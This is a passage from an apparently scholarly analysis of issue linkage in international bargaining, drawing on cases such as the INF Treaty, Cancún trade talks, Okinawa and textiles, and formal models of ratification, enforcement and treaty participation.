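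Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how Moscow came to drop this condition. In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told them his government still wanted the package. They replied that progress would require separate talks on each issue.

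On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended "untying the package". He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Such an initiative would also soften the bad publicity in Europe from new Soviet nuclear tests. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, agreed the next day.

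Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The missile-defence condition was one of several obstacles to the treaty. Moscow also made other large concessions in those ten months. In April Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new Oka, which his own military wanted to keep. He also offered more thorough inspections than the Americans were prepared for. In July he agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well as in Europe. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap his country's Pershing missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs.

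Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, point to a deeper change in Soviet thinking. By the mid-1970s, Soviet planners had realised that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy their advantage in conventional forces. Their doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50 and most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Gorbachev also thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, starting with cuts that included the intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

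This change helps explain why Gorbachev untied the package and later made concessions. But it cannot fully explain the treaty, because he already held these aims at Reykjavik, where the talks failed. Reagan also did not become more flexible about missile defence. When his advisers discussed the American position in September 1987, he sided with his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who opposed any change.

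The negotiations on strategic weapons are a partial comparison. Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve these weapons, but he still linked them to limits on missile defence. The Soviet Union relaxed that condition in 1989 and signed the START treaty with the United States in 1991. The strategic talks were also harder for other reasons, such as disputes over how to count different types of weapon. Still, the comparison suggests that dropping the missile-defence condition was necessary but not sufficient for the INF Treaty.

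Untying the package also had a disadvantage for Moscow, which had given up a bargaining chip and still had no limits on missile defence. In October 1987 Gorbachev complained that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". The sequencing model would predict this if Washington cared more about the intermediate-range missiles than about the strategic cuts, because its preferred issue had gone first.

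### Cancún and the Singapore issues

Trade ministers from the World Trade Organization met in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003 to advance the Doha Round of negotiations. One dispute was over investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation (simplifying customs procedures). These were called the "Singapore issues" after the 1996 conference that put them on the organisation's agenda. Ministers had agreed in 2001 that negotiating them would need an explicit consensus.

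The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted the new rules, which offered the Europeans gains to offset their concessions on farm trade. Many developing countries, especially in Africa, feared that the rules would be expensive to carry out and restrict their economic policies. On the last day the European Union offered to drop some of the issues, but African governments rejected all four and South Korea insisted on keeping them all. The chairman, the Mexican foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, then closed the conference.

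In 2004 the members dropped investment, competition and procurement from the round and began negotiating on trade facilitation. They concluded an agreement in Bali in 2013, and it took effect in 2017. Removing the three most contentious issues helped those negotiations begin.

It is less clear that the Singapore issues caused the failure at Cancún. Ministers also disagreed strongly about agriculture. Brazil, India, China and others had rejected a joint American and European proposal on farm trade, and four West African countries wanted an end to cotton subsidies. Derbez took up the Singapore issues first on the last day, so ministers never reached the final bargaining over farming, and nobody knows whether that bargaining would have succeeded. The 2004 decision also included a commitment to end farm export subsidies, which gave developing countries another reason to accept it.

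The Doha Round never finished, even after negotiators dropped three of the Singapore issues, and farm trade remained one of the central disputes. This is stronger evidence that agriculture mattered, because dropping those issues should have allowed the round to finish if they had been the main obstacle.

The trade facilitation agreement also became less demanding for the countries that had resisted it. Each developing country could decide which commitments to apply immediately, which to delay and which to apply only after receiving help. The agreement still succeeded as part of a package, though a smaller one. This Bali package also dealt with public food stockpiles, and in 2014 India held up the agreement's formal adoption until it got firmer assurances on stockpiling.

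### Alternatives to a single package

Negotiators who remove an issue can still settle it later, taking the issues in sequence as the superpowers did with intermediate-range and strategic missiles. The danger is that the side whose preferred issue is settled first has less reason to compromise on the next.

Parallel treaties are separate agreements that governments negotiate at about the same time and can join independently. In 1952 the United Nations decided to split a planned human rights covenant in two, and it adopted both covenants in 1966. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China ratified the economic, social and cultural covenant in 2001, but by 2023 it had not ratified the civil and political one, which it signed in 1998.

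Conconi and Perroni suggest adding clauses that make separate agreements compatible. For example, a trade treaty might allow its members to restrict imports from a country that violates an environmental treaty. This restores some linkage through enforcement but still lets governments negotiate each subject separately.

An optional clause puts the contested commitment in the treaty but binds only the states that accept it. For example, every member of the United Nations belongs to the International Court of Justice, but well under half have accepted the clause that gives the court general authority over their legal disputes. An optional clause can preserve a standard for governments to adopt later, though it does little to change the conduct of states that don't accept it.

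A framework convention sets out general aims and procedures, and later protocols add specific duties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-damaging chemicals. This approach worked less well for climate, because the United States joined the 1992 convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the emissions targets.

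These arrangements make it easier for a reluctant government to join, but they also remove most of the pressure to accept the contested issue. Some agreements keep more of the linkage. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 grouped its subjects into "baskets" within one text. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons puts its restrictions on different weapons in separate protocols and requires each state to accept at least two of them. A government can therefore leave out the protocol it likes least, but it must accept some limits to join.

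## Domestic approval: two-level games and veto players

A government may refuse an added issue because it objects to the issue itself, or because it knows that others at home would reject the package. Most of the bargaining models described so far cannot distinguish these cases, because they treat each country as one party with one set of payoffs. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as two connected games. In the first, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. In the second, each seeks approval for the agreement at home.

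Putnam calls this approval ratification, whether or not there is a formal vote. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. People at home can't rewrite the deal, because any change needs the other side's consent. They must therefore compare the deal with no deal, even if they can imagine a better one.

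### Why a small win-set can help or hurt

A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. In an invented example, countries A and B are negotiating how many laboratory inspections to allow each year. A wants more and B wants fewer. B's leadership would approve any number up to 60. In A's 100-member legislature, a treaty with 30 inspections would win 51 votes, one with 50 would win 67, and only one with at least 70 would win all 100.

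| Approval rule in A | Fewest inspections A can approve | Deals both countries can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 30 | 30 to 60 |
| Two-thirds | 50 | 50 to 60 |
| Unanimity | 70 | None |

A two-thirds rule helps A's negotiator because it eliminates the deals that A likes least. She can truthfully tell B that her legislature would reject 40 inspections. But a unanimity rule would leave nothing to agree on.

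American negotiators used this kind of leverage in the 1970s talks over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Such warnings can be bluffs, so the other side may insist that a negotiator secure some room for compromise at home before the talks begin.

A negotiator with a small win-set is also more likely to promise something she can't deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from breaking a promise out of self-interest. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports that raised the duty on some chemicals, but Congress would not approve the change. The other country may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart, and a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

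### How an added issue changes the votes

Putnam developed his theory partly from the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Each policy already had powerful supporters in its own government, but they had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt wanted the stimulus but pretended in public to resist it. American officials sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil imports.

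The three governments did almost everything they had promised. Putnam thinks they very probably would not have adopted these policies without the summit, at least not as soon or on the same scale, though he acknowledges this is hard to establish.

Putnam uses the term "synergistic linkage" for linking issues abroad in a way that gives people at home a choice they could not have created themselves. Suppose most legislators oppose lifting oil price controls, but some would accept it in return for more export jobs. They can't make that trade among themselves if the jobs depend on faster growth in other countries. An international deal can combine lifting the controls with that growth, and the measure may then pass even though nobody's preferences have changed.

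An added issue can also lose votes. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty on catastrophic AI risks has the support of 62 of 100 senators and needs 67. Adding a surveillance ban wins over nine senators who care about human rights. If three of the original supporters leave because they fear the ban would restrict American police, the treaty has 68 votes and passes. If six leave, it has 65 and fails. Even a ban that passes the Senate might rule out every version of the treaty that China would approve.

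The people with most at stake in an issue tend to hold the most extreme positions on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each group sets the national position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly reject the resulting package. Publicity can make compromise harder because it often draws in people who worry less about the talks failing. Adding a surveillance ban could therefore also reduce the room for compromise on the original limits, if it turned a technical negotiation into a public campaign.

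Yet a divided country can sometimes accept more deals than a united one. Putnam imagines two agreements, where 45 per cent of voters would accept only the first, 45 per cent only the second, and 10 per cent either. Each agreement could therefore win 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would accept only the first, the negotiator could offer only that one.

### When another veto player matters

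A majority is not enough if several people or bodies must each consent. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding another veto player can shrink the range of possible changes or leave it the same, but never enlarge it.

To see why, suppose a policy stands at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The legislature wants 50 and the president wants 80, and each will accept any policy closer to its goal than the present one. The legislature will accept anything between 20 and 80, and the president will accept anything above 20, so they can agree on anything between 20 and 80.

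If a second chamber also has a veto, the effect depends on what that chamber wants. If it wants 60, it will accept everything the other two can agree on, so its veto makes no difference. If it wants 30, it will accept nothing above 40, so the range shrinks to between 20 and 40. If it wants 10, it will block any increase.

Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player makes no difference, whatever the current policy, if its preferred policy lies between those of the existing veto players, a result he called the absorption rule. The number of veto players is therefore a poor predictor of deadlock, since ten who want similar things may block less than two who disagree.

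Linkage can allow a veto player that would otherwise not affect the outcome to block agreement. Suppose the second chamber wants 60 on inspections but no limits on surveillance, while the legislature and the president both want strict limits. The chamber would make no difference to a treaty on inspections alone, but it might block a package that includes surveillance. An added issue may also require the consent of a body that previously had no say, such as an interior ministry.

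### The power to choose the package

Musgrave's example of two deadlocked policies also shows what a president can gain by choosing which issues to link. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policies stand at ¾ and ¼. The legislature wants both at 1, and the foreign government wants both at 0. Neither policy can change alone, but a president who wants both at ½ can propose a package that moves them there.

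The legislature's distance from its goal would change as follows:

Before: √((¼)² + (¾)²) ≈ 0.79

After: √((½)² + (½)²) ≈ 0.71

The foreign government's distances are the same, so both accept the package and the president gets exactly what he wants.

The legislature could do better by making the offer itself. It could propose moving both policies to just under 0.56, which the foreign government would still barely prefer to the status quo. If the foreign government made the offer, it could get both down to just over 0.44. The president controls the agenda and so decides which of these packages comes to a vote. Musgrave suggests that the power to keep issues apart may matter even more.

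### Okinawa and textiles

Musgrave tested his model on President Nixon's decision to tie the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. Southern textile interests had helped Nixon win the 1968 election, and he wanted to reward them. He also feared that Congress would pass much broader trade restrictions if textiles did not get some protection. His economic advisers and the State Department opposed the limits, which Nixon privately conceded made no economic sense.

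Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly promised to recover Okinawa, but textile exporters were an important part of his political coalition. Kissinger arranged a bargain through a secret intermediary. At a summit in November 1969, Nixon agreed to return the island and Sato agreed to restrain textile exports. Sato also made a secret concession on American nuclear weapons at the Okinawa bases.

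Opposition at home then kept Sato from delivering the textile limits for almost two years. Musgrave thinks he was mostly trying to keep his promise, and Putnam cites the case as an example of involuntary defection. The Americans used Congress as leverage. In 1970 Kissinger told a Japanese delegation that the president could not veto a protectionist trade bill without a textile agreement. The White House also reminded Sato that Southern senators could block the Okinawa agreement if the president submitted it as a treaty.

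In August 1971 Nixon imposed a surcharge on imports. He then gave Japan until 15 October to settle the textile dispute and wouldn't tell its foreign minister what would happen after that. Japan signed on the last day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November.

The case supports Musgrave's claim that a president can use control of the agenda to force a linkage. It fits less well with his assumption that everyone knows what everyone else will accept, since Nixon, Kissinger and Sato all misjudged Japanese politics. Secrecy may have made matters worse. Synergistic linkage works by showing people at home what they will gain, but Sato had insisted on hiding the textile promise, so he could not easily ask the many Japanese who wanted Okinawa back to press the exporters. It is unclear whether the linkage would have succeeded without the surcharge and the deadline.

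Nixon's treatment of Taiwan shows that a leader who controls the agenda can also refuse to link issues. In April 1971 his treasury secretary, John Connally, suggested threatening to withdraw American forces from Taiwan and other textile exporters in the region. Nixon refused because he was secretly preparing an opening to Beijing, which Connally didn't know about. The textile lobby wanted limits on these countries' exports too, but it could not make the president use military protection to get them.

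### Using industry to open farm markets

A publicly known linkage can lead new groups to support an agreement at home. Davis studied this in American efforts to open Japanese and European farm markets, where well-organised farmers had long resisted foreign competition. Manufacturers in both places wanted better access to markets abroad. If they could get it only in a package that included farm trade, they had a reason to lobby against the farmers.

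*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), a working paper that preceded Davis's 2004 article, examined 156 negotiations between the United States and Japan and 114 between the United States and the European Union, from 1970 to 1999. Each case concerned one product or group of products, so a single trade round could supply many cases. Davis classified each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored the strength of the link between farming and other sectors from 0 to 3.

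| Score | Type of negotiation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Farm issues alone |
| 1 | Loosely connected talks on several sectors |
| 2 | The Tokyo Round of trade talks, 1973–79 |
| 3 | The Uruguay Round, 1986–94, or a single legal complaint covering farm and industrial goods |

Davis found that stronger linkage made major liberalisation substantially more likely in both Japan and Europe. Her analysis accounted for other influences, including American threats, budget pressures and the strength of Japan's ruling party.

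The difference between the two trade rounds helps explain why the link had to be credible. The Tokyo Round produced ten agreements, and governments could choose which to join. The United States said it could not accept the results without farm reforms, but didn't offer to reform its own farm protection. A Japanese manufacturer therefore had little reason to believe that farmers' resistance would harm its business.

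The Uruguay Round had a single-package rule, and this time the United States opened its own sensitive farm programmes to negotiation. In 1990 Latin American governments walked out of a meeting in Brussels, refusing to negotiate on anything without substantial farm reform. The following year the head of the trade organisation produced a draft that combined all the subjects in one text. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports, and the European Union agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 per cent. The Japanese government also passed a $6 billion programme for rural areas, compensating the losers at home as well as offering gains to industry.

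This evidence is stronger than a few chosen cases. However, every case with a score of 2 comes from the Tokyo Round, and many with a score of 3 come from the Uruguay Round, so other differences between the rounds could account for some of the effect. Products within the same round are also not fully independent observations.

A legal complaint could also open a market without linkage. Japan made its largest concession on beef in 1988, when it agreed to end its import quota after the United States brought a legal complaint. Those talks weren't tied to other trade issues. In Davis's analysis, a ruling against a policy was the most important single influence on Japan, though it had no significant effect on Europe.

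### Supporters who doubt the link

Even when negotiators write an added issue into a binding agreement, the people they hope to win over may doubt that anyone will enforce it. American governments have included environmental rules in trade agreements since the 1990s, partly to gain the support of environmental groups. Some of these groups have supported the agreements, but others, such as the Sierra Club, have tended to oppose them.

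In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee examined the positions of 32 environmental groups on ten sets of trade negotiations and rules between 2002 and 2023. Groups with more ties to intergovernmental environmental organisations, such as observer status or a partnership, were more likely to support linking trade and environmental issues. This held after Lee controlled for the groups' revenue, campaign donations and access to government, and for the legal strength of the environmental rules.

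Lee argues that these ties help a group discover violations and press its government to act. Under the US-Peru trade agreement, for example, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group, looked for illegal logging. It compared export permits issued under the international convention on endangered species with Peruvian officials' reports from the forests where companies claimed to have cut the timber, and found that the records didn't match. A group unfamiliar with the permit system would have struggled to find this evidence.

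The ties may not be the whole explanation, because groups that prefer working with governments may be more likely both to join international bodies and to support trade deals. Lee also counted a group as supportive if it made specific demands that negotiators could meet, even if it did not endorse the agreement. Still, the pattern helps explain why adding an issue can fail to win the votes negotiators expect. A human rights group might reasonably oppose an AI treaty containing a surveillance ban if the group could not find out whether police had switched off a banned system.

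### Approval in a one-party state

Putnam's model does not require elections. He points out that Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev took his decision to untie the missile package to the Politburo.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's senior leaders make the main decision in private beforehand, so a public defeat is very unlikely. That decision may involve the ministries, security services and armed forces whose work the agreement would affect. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found in *Policy Making in China* (1988) that even decisions about energy projects required long bargaining among ministries and provinces.

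China's top leader can overrule a ministry more easily than an American president can overrule the Senate. But officials can still delay an agreement or carry it out badly, which Putnam would count as a failure of ratification. China's signature on a treaty also doesn't guarantee formal ratification, since it has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Secrecy makes it harder for Chinese negotiators to use a small win-set as leverage. An American negotiator can point to a hostile senator's speech, while a Chinese official who says that the security services would never agree may have no public evidence. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing sometimes solves this problem by allowing nationalist protests. Because these protests are risky to allow and politically damaging to stop, they can convince foreigners that the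 government has little room to compromise.

### Treaty, executive agreement or political statement

In the United States, the form of an agreement determines who can block it. The main options are:

| Form | Approval needed besides the president's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Interim limits on nuclear missiles, 1972 |
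| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None, if the president already has the necessary legal powers | Settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, 1981 |
| Political statement | None, because it creates no legal obligation | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |

Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty even if the other 66 and the whole House of Representatives support it. An executive agreement that needs majorities in both houses avoids this obstacle but gives the House a veto. If the president acts alone, Congress has no formal vote, but it can still pass a conflicting law or refuse to fund the agreement.

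Congress can also add issues, as it did in 1974 when the Jackson–Vanik amendment tied trade benefits for communist countries to freedom of emigration. The same trade law guaranteed future trade agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments, because Congress had seen that other governments would hesitate to make concessions if it could later change the deal.

Political statements are the easiest agreements to approve and to abandon. A new president can drop one without breaking international law, so another government may offer less in return for it. A statement also can't change American law. If one part of a package requires new legislation, Congress can block the whole package by rejecting that part. For example, a president could announce limits on catastrophic AI risks in a joint statement, but linking those limits to rules on police cameras might make them depend on a vote in Congress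 about the cameras.

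## Linking the enforcement of agreements and the right to take part

A government may break an agreement even after winning approval for it at home. No world authority can force them to comply, so a treaty lasts only while each member expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Linking the treaty to other issues can change that comparison after signing, even if linkage played no part in the bargaining.

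### Enforcing two promises together

Suppose two governments cooperate on an issue year after year. One of them could cheat and gain t before the other noticed. The other would then stop cooperating for good, which would cost the cheat p in every later year. The promise holds if

t ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × p

Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit next year is worth to the government today. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last another year. A loss of p next year counts as δp today, the same loss a year later counts as δ²p, and so on. These losses add up to the right-hand side of the condition.

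When δ is 0.5, the fraction equals 1, so the government simply compares t with p. The table uses invented numbers for two issues.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Issue 2 alone | 2.5 | 2 | No |
| Both, enforced together | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Both, if cheating on issue 2 gains 5 | 6 | 4 | No |

Under joint enforcement, cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both. A government that plans to cheat on one issue therefore has no reason to keep its promise on the other, so it weighs the gain from breaking both promises against the loss of cooperation on both issues. The threat of losing cooperation on issue 1 is more than enough to deter cheating on that issue, and the excess covers the shortfall on issue 2. This benefit is separate from the gains from trading concessions and can arise even when the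 parties have identical priorities.

In the last row, the temptation on issue 2 is too large for issue 1 to offset. The linked agreement fails, and the governments lose the cooperation on issue 1 that they could have had without linking the two issues.

They can avoid that loss if the terms are flexible. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that linked punishments can sustain any cooperation that separate ones could. At worst, governments can ask for nothing on issue 2. If the gain and loss on that issue shrink in proportion to the obligation, they could keep up to a third of the obligation in this example. The danger comes from an all-or-nothing package, such as one with a ban that nobody will weaken.

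Governments sometimes punish a violation on one issue by retaliating on another. Ecuador won permission from the World Trade Organization to ignore some of its intellectual property obligations to the European Union, in retaliation for the Union's restrictions on banana imports.

A threat to end all cooperation forever is harder to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the government that made it, and both sides would then have reason to renegotiate. Limão acknowledges this problem but expects it to weaken linked and separate enforcement alike, without changing how they compare.

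### When the issues affect each other

The table assumes that the two issues are separable, meaning that their gains and losses add up. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, found that linking separable issues helps by moving spare deterrence to where governments need it. Linkage helps more when the issues are substitutes, and the opposite happens when they are complements.

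Issues are substitutes if doing well on one makes success on the other less valuable. Two treaties that both bring in revenue might be substitutes, because a government short of money values the next million more than a rich one does. Suppose that a government would gain 2.5 by cheating on either treaty alone and lose 2 when that treaty ended, so neither would hold by itself. It might gain only 3.5 by cheating on both, because the second windfall matters less than the first. It might lose 4.5 if both treaties ended, because it would then be short of money. The two treaties would therefore hold if they were linked.

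When two promises are complements, a government gains more by breaking both than the sum of what it would gain by breaking each alone. Suppose that breaking either one alone would bring a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 2, while breaking both would bring a gain of 4.5 and a loss of 4. Each promise looks safe when judged separately, but the government would break both because it would come out 0.5 ahead.

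Separating the treaties does not solve this problem, because a government can cheat on both on the same day. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) therefore narrowed the earlier warning about complements. Linkage does harm only if it prevents a government from handing the issues to independent agencies that cannot coordinate a joint breach. In the example, each agency would compare a gain of 1.5 with a loss of 2 and keep its promise. A single treaty run by one ministry would not have that protection.

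Such agencies must be hard to overrule. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliamentary debate and approval before the government can change an agency's instructions is enough. That safeguard would be much weaker in a country whose parliament rarely opposes its leaders. The model also leaves out the administrative costs and complexity of linking issues, so its general preference for one "grand international agreement" is less persuasive as practical advice.

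### Creating enforcement or only moving it

Linkage may strengthen one promise by weakening another. Limão examined this possibility in a model of two identical countries that set tariffs and tax polluting production. Acting alone, each country would set higher tariffs and lower pollution taxes than would be best for the two together.

If the policies are independent, linkage can only move enforcement between them. Suppose the threat of retaliation is just strong enough to keep tariffs at zero but too weak to support the best pollution tax. Allowing a very small tariff would do almost no harm and would leave each country with less to gain by cheating on trade. The countries could use the spare deterrence to enforce a higher pollution tax. Both would be better off overall, but people who buy imported goods would pay more.

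Limão thinks tariffs are probably easier to enforce than environmental rules. A country can withhold trade concessions from a partner that cheats, but it cannot exclude that partner from the benefits of lower greenhouse-gas emissions. This difference supports the fear among some defenders of free trade that linkage would protect the environment but make markets less open.

Linking tariffs and pollution taxes can create new enforcement, and so allow more cooperation on both, when a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more attractive. A country that cheats by raising its tariff then has less to gain from cutting its pollution tax as well. Limão calls these policies "strategic complements", although they affect cheating in the same way as the policies Spagnolo calls substitutes. The labels differ because Limão compares the levels of the two policies, and a cheating country would raise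 its tariff but lower its pollution tax.

In the model, this happens only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. These industries produce more when tariffs are higher, so a government that favours them has more reason to cut their pollution tax too. Limão concludes that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries if they give pollution a low priority.

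### How people respond to linked games

In *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) tested linked enforcement in a laboratory. Each participant played two repeated games in which cheating paid in the short run but mutual cooperation paid more over time. Some played both games with the same partner, so they could punish cheating in one game by refusing to cooperate in the other. The rest had a different partner for each game.

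The games differed in how tempting it was to cheat. According to the *Online Appendix to "Multigame Contact"*, cooperation was theoretically possible in the easy game if the chance of another round was at least 0.11, and in the hard game if it was at least 0.52. When the same two people played both games, a chance of 0.38 was enough. For the sessions where the chance was 0.5, theory therefore predicted the same benefit from linkage as in the table above, because cooperation in the hard game was possible only if the pair also played the easy one.

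Yet having the same partner in both games did not raise the overall rate of cooperation. In an earlier version of the study, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues report that people often linked their strategies. Linking helped them cooperate in both games but made them less likely to cooperate in only one. Some pairs may therefore have lost cooperation in the easier game while trying to secure it in the harder one, even though in theory they could have had both.

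### Who joins a linked agreement

A government can escape a treaty's penalties by never joining. This is a particular problem for public goods such as a stable climate, because countries that stay out still benefit from what the members do. Participation linkage gives them a reason to join by reserving some other benefit for members.

Carraro and Marchiori model this with an environmental treaty and an agreement to share research. Outsiders also benefit from the cleaner environment, but members can keep some or all of the research benefits to themselves. Identical countries first vote on whether to link the two agreements, and the decision must be unanimous. Each country then decides what to join.

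The model assumes that linkage brings more countries into the environmental treaty. Carraro and Marchiori then prove that the linked agreement can have no more members than the research agreement would have had on its own. Once the environmental treaty grows beyond the size it could sustain by itself, each member would gain on that issue by leaving and stays only for the research benefits. Some countries that would have joined a separate research agreement will find those benefits too small to justify the environmental costs.

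Suppose ten countries would all share research but only three would sign an environmental treaty. Linking the two produces one agreement with six members, three more than the environmental treaty would have had alone and four fewer than the research agreement.

A country votes for linkage only if the worst result it could get with linkage is better than the best it could get without. Its best result without linkage is to share research while leaving environmental protection to others. Suppose this gives it 5 from research and 4 from the environment, or 9 in total. As a member of the linked agreement, it would get 3 from the smaller research group and 7 from the better-protected environment, or 10 in total. If that is its worst result under linkage, it votes in favour. If the smaller research group were worth only 1, the total would be 8 and the country would vote against.

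Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, are more pessimistic, finding that linking independent issues reduces total welfare unless members can exclude outsiders almost completely from the second issue's benefits. Linkage can increase both cooperation and welfare when the issues are what they call complements. This finding concerns the size of the membership, so it does not contradict Spagnolo's warning about joint cheating.

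### Tying trade to climate membership

Trade is an obvious benefit to withhold, because a country can raise tariffs on one partner without raising them on others. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. In his simulations, whether all, some or no countries joined depended on the carbon tax and tariff rates.

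Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, question his assumption that non-members would agree in advance not to retaliate. They argue that such a promise would not be credible, because the threat of retaliation normally stops countries from raising tariffs.

If outsiders do retaliate, a country's best choice depends on how many others join. In an example with invented numbers that follows the reasoning of Barrett and Dannenberg's model, each of nine countries loses 3 if it cuts emissions and 1 for every country with which it has a tariff war. If five of the other eight have joined, a new member would lose 3 by cutting emissions and 3 more in tariff wars with the three outsiders, or 6 in total. By staying out, it would fight the five members and lose only 5. If six have joined, it would lose 5 by joining and 6 by staying out.

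Each country wants to join once six others have, but not before. The club may end up with all nine members or none. If the tariff wars cost too little compared with the savings on emissions, no country joins, however many others have.

A treaty can reduce this risk by taking effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol set such a minimum and also banned trade in ozone-damaging chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early adoption of the protocol by some countries led others to adopt it. But the protocol restricted trade in the same chemicals it was meant to eliminate. A tariff on all goods would be a much broader threat and would probably provoke more retaliation.

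Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the two approaches in a laboratory. Under the unilateral rule, a single player's vote made everyone play the linked game. Under the multilateral rule, linkage took effect only if enough players voted for it that joining became worthwhile for the rest. Groups attempted linkage more often under the unilateral rule but succeeded less often when they tried. Groups did better overall under the multilateral rule, especially when trade mattered little compared with the public good.

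The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), adds that a majority vote was not enough unless the majority was also committed to the agreement.

### Hidden breaches and false alarms

Limão assumes that each government sees what the other has done at the end of every period, but monitoring in real treaties is often slow and uncertain. In the earlier example, suppose cheating on issue 1 goes unnoticed for two years instead of one. The cheat gains 1 in the first year and the equivalent of 0.5 in the second, while the later losses are now worth only 1 today. Because the total gain of 1.5 exceeds those losses, even the promise that held comfortably by itself fails.

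Some breaches, such as a police force's secret scoring system, may never be detected. In the linked agreement described earlier, cheating gains 1 on issue 1 and 2.5 on issue 2. If the other government always notices a breach on issue 1 but may miss one on issue 2, a cheat has a reason to break only the second promise. It would gain 2.5 and risk losing 4, so the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 62.5 per cent. Without linkage, issue 2 would fail even if detection were certain. Linkage can therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring.

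But if the chance of detection is only 50 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2 and the government cheats. When the other side eventually catches it, cooperation on issue 1 ends too.

False alarms do more damage to linked agreements than to separate ones. If two issues each have a 5 per cent chance every year of producing a mistaken accusation, and any accusation ends the agreement, then separate agreements would last 20 years on average, while a linked one would last only about ten because an error on either issue would end cooperation on both.

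The risk of a mistaken breakdown also makes cheating more attractive, since a government has less to lose if it expects cooperation to end soon anyway. With these error rates, the loss from cheating on the linked agreement falls from 4 to about 3.3, which is less than the gain of 3.5. The linked agreement therefore fails, even though each government would always detect real cheating. An agreement on issue 1 alone would survive, because the loss from cheating falls only from 2 to about 1.8 and the gain is still only 1.

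Mistakes do less harm when punishments are temporary. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that a price-fixing cartel could survive uncertain information by responding to suspicious price falls with a limited price war. However, a shorter punishment also deters less, and the linked agreement in the example has only slightly more deterrence than it needs.

Governments could instead end cooperation only if they saw signs of cheating on both issues. If the errors are independent, two false alarms would coincide only once in 400 years on average, but a government could cheat on one issue with little fear of punishment. Another option is to respond to a suspected breach on the issue concerned and withdraw cooperation on the other only after an inspection confirmed it. This would protect issue 1 from many mistakes, but a government that cheated on issue 2 could keep its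 gains for as long as it could delay the inspectors.

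## When human rights are the added issue: Helsinki, Jackson–Vanik and China's trade status

Human-rights conditions differ from most of the added issues discussed so far, such as tariffs, missiles and cross-border pollution, because they concern how a government treats its own people rather than other states. Governments have put such conditions into bargains over trade and security several times, with very different results.

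### Why these concessions are hard to buy

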